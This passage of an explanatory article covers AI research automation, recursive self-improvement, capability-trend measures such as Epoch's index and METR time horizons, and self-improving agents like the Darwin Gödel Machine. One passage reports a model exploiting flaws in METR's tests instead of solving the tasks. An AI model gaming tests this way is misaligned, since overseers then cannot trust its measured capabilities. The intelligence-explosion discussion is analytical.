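# How AI Could Speed Up Its Own Progress: Self-Improvement, Feedback Loops and the Measured Pace

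## What does it mean for AI to speed up its own development?

AI research automation means handing over AI research and engineering work, in part or in full, from people to AI systems. It differs from the automation of most other work because a better AI system can help build the next one. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026, describes a loop in which more capable AI can do more research, and that research yields more capable AI. The primer describes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Institute is uncertain how far and how fast the handover will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

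### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which generate text by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Production starts with pretraining. Engineers feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Understanding AI*, a guide on a software developer's website, likens this to a loop that runs many times over. The run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by a group that includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and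 Anthropic. (R&D is research and development.)

A pretrained model continues text, and making it useful takes further training. One step is instruction tuning, which Harvard's Belfer Center glossary describes as training on many examples of tasks with correct responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens the patterns behind the attempts that succeed. When a computer can check success, for instance by running code against its tests, the training signal is called a verifiable reward.

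In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits verifiable rewards with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, but argues that strength on checkable tasks need not carry over to everything else a self-improving system would need. AI research includes work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and work that is much harder to score, such as deciding whether a research direction deserves a year of effort.

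Developers then test the model's abilities, check it for dangerous behaviour, and release it if they are satisfied. Their staff often begin using new models in their own research before the public gets them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from leading AI companies, among others. A model can therefore be helping to build its successor while outsiders still judge the field by older releases.

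### The inputs to progress

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) writes that AI progress depends on computing power, data and research work. Computing power, or compute, comes from chips. Developers divide it among training new models, running finished ones and testing research ideas. The share used to test ideas is called experiment compute. Data used to mean mostly internet text and demonstrations by human experts, but it now also includes text generated by models and their attempts at problems whose answers can be checked.

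Toner and colleagues divide AI research work roughly by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with the engineering, above all coding.

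Much of this work improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. A method that needs a third as much computing power has a compute multiplier of 3. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains a model with 100 units of computing power. A year later it has twice as many chips and can use 200 units, and its researchers have found methods that get the same result with a third of the computing power. The new training run is worth 200 × 3 = 600 of the old units, so effective compute has grown sixfold. After a second year at the same rates, hardware has contributed a factor of 4 and software a factor of 9, so effective compute is 36 times what it was at the start.

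The measure is convenient but somewhat crude. Toner and colleagues note that companies have begun to track it by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, or level of prediction error. A multiplier calculated this way reflects better pretraining but misses much of what developers gain later from reinforcement learning or from a better scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

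### The feedback loops

AI can feed back into these inputs by several routes:

- An AI system can improve itself directly, for example by rewriting its own scaffold or by producing the examples on which its next version trains.
- Developers can use AI to build AI. Here the loop runs through a whole company, with people choosing the goals and AI systems doing a growing part of the work.
- AI can help engineers design better chips, and the money that AI earns can buy more of them.
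- AI output, research ideas and public attention circulate online. Later models train on some of that text, rival developers pick up the ideas, and attention brings in users and investment.

These routes work at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Recent writing therefore concentrates on software. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to automate the entire development cycle could set off a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, while the stock of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

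### Feedback, acceleration and explosion

Positive feedback requires only that better AI makes further improvement easier than it would otherwise have been. For progress to accelerate, each improvement of the same size must also arrive sooner than the one before.

Take a developer whose effective compute doubles every twelve months. Its models become good enough to help with research, and the next doubling takes nine months. If the doublings after that take seven, five and four months, progress is accelerating. If every later doubling takes nine months, the developer has gained a one-off increase in speed and kept it. If they take ten, twelve and fifteen months, the loop is fading, even though AI still contributes and each doubling would have taken longer without it. Positive feedback is at work in every one of these cases. (Acceleration can also happen with no feedback at all, as when investors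 simply pay for more chips.)

Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. "Fast takeoff" and "FOOM" are looser names for much the same thing. Belief in an intelligence explosion is widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, according to the introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

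A feedback loop can fade because research gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and Chan and colleagues note that fields from computer hardware to drug development have needed more and more labour to sustain the same rate of progress. AI adds labour, but the remaining problems also require more of it. The returns to research effort, or r, describe this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A fully automated loop accelerates only while r is above 1.

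Chip design is an example of an ordinary feedback loop. Better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips, and this has gone on without causing runaway progress. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because it could take over a larger share of the work. A sufficiently capable AI system could replace engineers on task after task instead of only helping them, so each advance would speed up a larger part of the process.

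Even an AI system that could do all the work of AI development would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In the 2007 paper *Self-Improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall supposed that humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another equal, but it does not follow that either could keep improving without limit.

The experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about which pattern to expect, and Toner and colleagues describe several. In the explosive one, a productivity boost that starts at perhaps 20 percent grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. In the "fizzle", automation keeps spreading, but the research it produces is too weak to drive further gains, and capabilities level off. A third pattern follows Amdahl's law from computer science, by which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up come to limit the whole. If AI did 80 percent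 of the work instantly, the remaining 20 percent would still limit the overall gain to fivefold. In a fourth, the "pie" expands, and progress continually calls for new kinds of human contribution. Early data can fit all of these patterns, since the same rise in automation can look to one observer like the start of an explosion and to another like rapid progress toward the next bottleneck.

### Time saved, labour uplift and progress speed-up

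Reports on how AI affects research often quote a single multiplier, but these multipliers measure different things. The narrowest measure is time saved on a task. One successful machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that AI could take 30 minutes to finish some well-chosen tasks that would have taken him hours. If a task would have taken him three hours, that is a sixfold speedup.

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers as a whole. Suppose AI makes researchers six times faster at tasks that fill 20 hours of a 40-hour week. Those tasks now take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the other 20 hours are unchanged, so the same work takes a little over 23 hours. The uplift is about 1.7, before deducting the time people spend checking what the AI produced.

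Progress speed-up is how many times faster capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period, and it is smaller still. In the effective compute example above, hardware doubled and software efficiency tripled in a year. If AI made software progress twice as fast, software efficiency would grow ninefold in a year while hardware still doubled, so effective compute would grow 18-fold instead of sixfold. At the old pace, 18-fold growth would take about 1.6 years, so doubling the speed of software progress makes overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

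Doubling the speed of software progress would take much more than twice the labour, because easy ideas run out and all experiments share a limited supply of chips. Linch gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. The newsletter, which campaigns for slower AI development, compares two figures. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI testing organisation METR, estimates that AI has made research at Anthropic about ten times faster, while by METR's measure the company's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. The figures are compatible because Cotra's estimate concerns labour, while METR's measure concerns results.

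### From Good's machine to the usage of 2026

The idea is much older than the technology. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, records that Alan Turing in 1951 already expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. The feedback argument came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. That guess now looks wrong, because AI systems became useful for research while people were still doing a large part of it.

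Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, and called it the last invention they need ever make. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes Good's condition, which shorter quotations omit, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it.

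Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast, because it leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each would take to build. It also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, whereas the present debate is largely about what happens before such a machine exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, moved the starting point earlier with the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes this as a system that rewrites its own software and serves as the starting point for recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AI might far surpass the human level very quickly. The idea of one program redesigning itself persisted. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via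 Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) still focused on self-improving software, and analysed how the limits of computation would restrict it.

People have used the term more broadly since large language models arrived. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because an earlier model had helped to generate its training data. By late 2026, Linch was writing that the world was already in the early-to-middle stages of recursive self-improvement, while the AI Security Institute's primer used the phrase only for full automation with no human intervention. The disagreement is partly about what the phrase means. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is, and in current practice a company improves, with its staff, chips and data, more than any single program does.

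Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in September 2026 to conflating delegating a task to AI, automating the task, and automating a whole process. He added that automating a process need not speed up progress, let alone lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. Narayanan expects people to remain necessary in the gaps between tasks, where the work is hard to specify. Under recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, AI would do that work too. AI systems would develop more capable successors without human help, and those successors would do the same. AI-assisted coding, however much of it a company does, counts as AI research automation rather than recursive self-improvement in this sense.

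## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and has the pace changed?

AI capabilities are improving quickly, and by most available measures the pace picked up during 2024, though the size of the increase depends on the measure. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it indirectly, using a combined score on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the price of getting a given result.

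### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), to compare models over time. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because it no longer separates good models once they all get nearly full marks. Models from 2022 would also have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for today's models.

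The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, using the models that took several tests to link the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes the formula for a mathematics index that the group built on the same principle. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

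P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73 percent chance, and a model two units above it has an 88 percent chance. Further gains in ability raise the score by smaller and smaller amounts, which is why easy tests stop distinguishing between strong models. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so a model family that gains units at a steady rate is improving its odds exponentially.

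Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between their scores. The zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so a 10 percent higher score does not mean that a model is 10 percent more capable.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that even the differences between scores mean much. Lewis argues that telling whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each extra point always stands for the same amount of improvement, and that nobody has one. Benchmarks may rank models in roughly the right order while stretching or squeezing the gaps between them. If Lewis is right, a bend in the ECI trend could come from the index rather than the models. This objection is serious and also applies to time horizons,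 but it is somewhat weaker when the trends in measures built in quite different ways bend at about the same time.

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year over the previous two years to about 15 over the latest two years of its data. A gain equal to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and GPT-5's would have taken two and a half years at the earlier pace and takes 16 months at the later one.

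### The length of task a model can finish

Kwa and colleagues (2025), of METR, proposed a unit that is easier to picture, the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses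 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, rather than an experienced employee. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

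In the original data, time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year, so horizons grew 3.6-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more long tasks, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 6.9-fold growth a year. The uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days corresponds to growth of between 5-fold and 11-fold a year. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year, though that figure is based on only a few models.

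The new tasks account for part of the change. METR's older set of tasks gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the newer set gives 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Adding them lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. But the older set also shows an acceleration, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024.

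ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR happened to give harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

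Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They generally are, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length adds almost no difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

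METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at under 4 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at an hour. Some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 may reflect the fact that frontier models were moving through a range where extra task length adds little difficulty. That can't explain the growth that followed, because extra length does add difficulty on the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 113 days.

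### The cost of a fixed result

A third measure is the price of a given level of AI performance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI that this price has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, it falls roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman and Emberson found that AI got cheaper faster than any other transformative technology in their comparison, including DNA sequencing, by a factor of four, and lithium batteries, by a factor of 18.

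This figure measures how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, not how quickly the best models improve. It combines the effects of better software, better chips and developers' pricing decisions. Because it is an average over three years, it can't show whether the pace has changed. It matters for the feedback loop because a developer can run far more AI researchers of a given quality on the same budget each year.

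### Testing for a change of pace

A bend is easy to draw through a scatter of points, so Epoch AI's April 2026 study used a more careful test. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits. In the table, y is the measure and t is time.

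| Curve | Form | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new pace, or both, when reasoning models arrived |
| Piecewise linear | At most one bend | One change of pace, on a date that the data determine |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
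| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Pace becomes infinite on a finite date |

Because the study takes the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line there already stands for steady exponential growth.

A flexible curve can fit past data very well and still be useless for prediction, so the researchers used cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting the next six months of results, then added one more data point and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four different ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. Their broad conclusions held in all four.

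Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The data therefore support a faster pace than before 2024, but they don't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising, and only a continuing rise would look like the start of an explosion.

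A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, so Epoch AI found no acceleration on that benchmark. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not the setting developers have been training them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. The result is weak evidence on its own, though it fits the idea that the speed-up was strongest where developers focused their training.

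### What happened in 2024

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The first reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI can't separate their effects.

Their combined effect shows in Epoch AI's scores. In November 2024 OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, scored about 130. The reasoning model o1, from December, scored 142. GPT-4.5, a model without this kind of reasoning that OpenAI released in February 2025, reached only 137. Epoch AI dates the bend in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. This gap may simply be a result of the fitting, since a bend fitted to data that contain a sudden jump tends to fall before the jump.

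It seems unlikely that AI systems doing research caused the change. METR estimates that the leading models of early 2024 could complete tasks only minutes long half the time, with GPT-4o at about six minutes. Such a system can help a programmer with short pieces of code, but it can't do much of the work of inventing a new training method. People devised the methods and ran the experiments, perhaps with some help from coding assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the roughly twofold acceleration there since October 2025. Models could do much more by then, and that acceleration needs a separate explanation.

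### Is the progress narrower than it looks?

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have put special effort into both, and both offer verifiable rewards. Epoch AI itself warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for circulating the time-horizon chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In its explanation of the chart, METR rejects that reading because its tasks are tidy and self-contained, unlike most jobs, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

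METR has since tried to measure performance on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November 2026, includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

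Models have also improved at designing tests, a task with no automatic check. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two verbal grades are too coarse to give a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes the performance of the company's own coding agents as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models. Both are computer work at the same company, so even "coding" is too broad a category to have a single rate of progress.

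Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of real tasks that agents complete with 80 percent reliability to the length implied by the benchmark trend. The real-task figures are based on data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the trend implies 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the trend is 133 and 177 times higher, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict.

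The slow growth is a stronger objection than the gap in level. METR already expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it had found similar exponential trends in other fields that started from different levels. But if the slow growth lasted, benchmark trends would be a poor guide to the speed of actual research. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's figures are a good reason not to equate "a week-long task" on METR's chart with a week of a researcher's job, but they don't yet show that capabilities have stopped accelerating.

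### When the tests run out

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and by May METR was marking every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

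In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours. Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth had clearly outrun the forecast, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much.

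Saturation tends to hide progress rather than exaggerate it, because a model can't score above 100 percent on a test however much it improves. With time horizons, however, a few lucky successes on the longest tasks can raise the estimate substantially.

METR's November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

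Developers can also write harder benchmarks, but models now reach high scores on them quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, so changing the setup alone added almost 30 points. These gains are evidence that progress extends beyond programming and mathematics, although a computer can still check whether a model has succeeded in these environments.

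Some tests are still hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers eleven commercially valuable fields, including chip design, law, materials science and AI self-improvement. The best model scored 12 percent. That leaves researchers room to measure further progress, but after ARC-AGI-3 it would be rash to assume that scores will stay low.

### A jump or a trend?

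If reasoning models brought a single large gain, a trend line that spans it will look steeper for a while, even after progress has returned to its earlier pace. The gain could plausibly be a one-time jump because reinforcement learning began as a small part of training budgets, so developers could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total budget. For this reason, some observers expected time horizons to go back to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027.

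Earlier data were already evidence against one isolated leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that scaled-up reinforcement learning might push METR's time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. It didn't, and 2025 had brought no very large jumps by then. The horizon's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, compared with about 210 historically.

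The 2026 results so far do not show the slowdown. A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no slower than the 131 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2023. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they are poor evidence of further acceleration, but they are hard to reconcile with a return to doubling every seven months. Stewart wrote in October that the upward trend in the ECI "continues unabated". The past year fairly clearly rules out that the gain of 2024 was a brief spurt, though the budget argument may still prove right in 2027.

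### Half the time is not very often

A system with a given 50 percent time horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length. This is sometimes fine for research, because a person or a program can check the result and try again. Such a system is much less useful when a hidden mistake could spoil an expensive training run. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent reliability, which are shorter but have followed a very similar trend. It doesn't publish them at 99 percent, because that would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

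Real work seems to be less predictable than METR's tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, whereas Naam's comparison implies that they reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If both figures describe roughly the same agents, a job's length only weakly predicts whether an agent will finish it. Critics told Naam that some of the tasks may be impossible, in which case some failures don't reflect the agent's ability. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent reliability at any length.

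Measures of success can also be unreliable. METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task.

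## How can an AI system improve itself?

An AI system can help improve its model's weights (or parameters), the scaffold around the model, or the algorithms and code that developers use to train models. The procedure is much the same in each case. The system proposes a change, a test scores the result, and the change stays if the score goes up.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. A bounded loop improves a system against a fixed, external test. It tends to converge because a system that passes everything the test can measure can't improve its score any further. An open-ended loop also changes the test, or the procedure that produces the improvements, so it has no such fixed limit. Nearly all of the papers study bounded loops. In these, a computer typically produces the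 scores and people check the outcome before anyone relies on it.

### Training on its own attempts

A model can improve its weights by practising on problems with verifiable rewards. The developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, and the model writes several attempts at each. A program runs tests or compares the final answers with the known ones. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the adjusted model writes the next batch. An early version of this method, STaR, keeps only the worked solutions that reach the right answer, trains the model on them and starts again.

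Suppose a model solves a problem in two attempts out of eight. Training on those two successes may raise its success rate on similar problems. The model would learn little from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves provides no successful attempts to train on. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time, and developers need harder ones as it improves.

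Checking only the final answer also lets lucky guesses through. Chen and colleagues describe a method, ReST-MCTS*, that searches through many partial solutions to work out which intermediate steps help reach a correct answer. This gives the model better examples to learn from.

In self-play, the model also supplies the problems. R-Zero, for example, starts with a single base model and no human-written tasks. One copy, the Challenger, learns to set problems at the limit of what another copy, the Solver, can do, and both improve through training. Self-play took chess and Go programs past the best human players, but in those games the rules determine who has won. For language models, self-play works best where a program can verify the answers, as in theorem proving. Elsewhere, the Challenger may settle on a narrow range of problems that happen to earn rewards, leaving the Solver little new to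 learn.

For the many tasks that have no automatic check, a model can grade its own answers. In a self-rewarding model, the same weights produce the answers and the grades, so training can improve both abilities together. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it in an answer and then mark that answer correct. One of the surveyed studies found that when rewards depend on the model's confidence, training most strongly reinforces its most confident mistakes.

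Reliable scores don't guarantee stable training either. Another study in the survey trained models to write code using a verifiable reward. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

Researchers also disagree about how much this kind of training adds. Some argue that it mostly brings out reasoning the base model could already do. If so, repeating the loop would eventually exhaust the abilities learned in pretraining, and further progress would need a better base model or new information from outside.

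### Rewriting the scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

Their system starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that gives it tools. The agent is allowed to rewrite the program but not the model. Rewriting the program is itself a coding task, so a better coding agent should be better at improving itself. The starting agent had only a command line and a basic file editor. It solved 20 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects.

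One full cycle goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of working agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature, such as a more precise editing tool.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and builds the feature into its own code, which creates a child agent.
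4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. The child joins the archive as long as it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks. It could view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text, while the original agent had to view or replace the whole file. It also tried a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt.

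The archive matters because a change that lowers an agent's score at first can lead to a better agent later. Twice in the winning agent's ancestry, a child scored lower than its parent, but later descendants outscored both. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, and it did worse.

In another comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, no matter how good the later agents became. Scores rose early but soon flattened out. This is the study's best evidence that improvements lead to further improvements, because the only difference was whether improved agents could make the next improvements.

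The rise to 50 percent probably includes some luck, since the researchers picked the best of many agents using the same tasks that had guided the search. But most of the rise isn't luck, because the winning agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. When the researchers switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19 percent.

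It is less clear that the system went beyond what people already knew how to do. The researchers had deliberately started with a very simple agent, and the final one was only about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed and still behind the best proprietary agents.

The system also couldn't change its own rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and later projects have worked on this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by the success of their whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, whose agents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. This brings Hyperagents closer to the open-ended kind of loop.

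### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Coding benchmarks are only a stand-in for AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to actual research. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains. It writes and tests new versions until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then submits one of them. While working, the agent sees only a public score. Each submission also gets a private score, based on data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores over all tasks.

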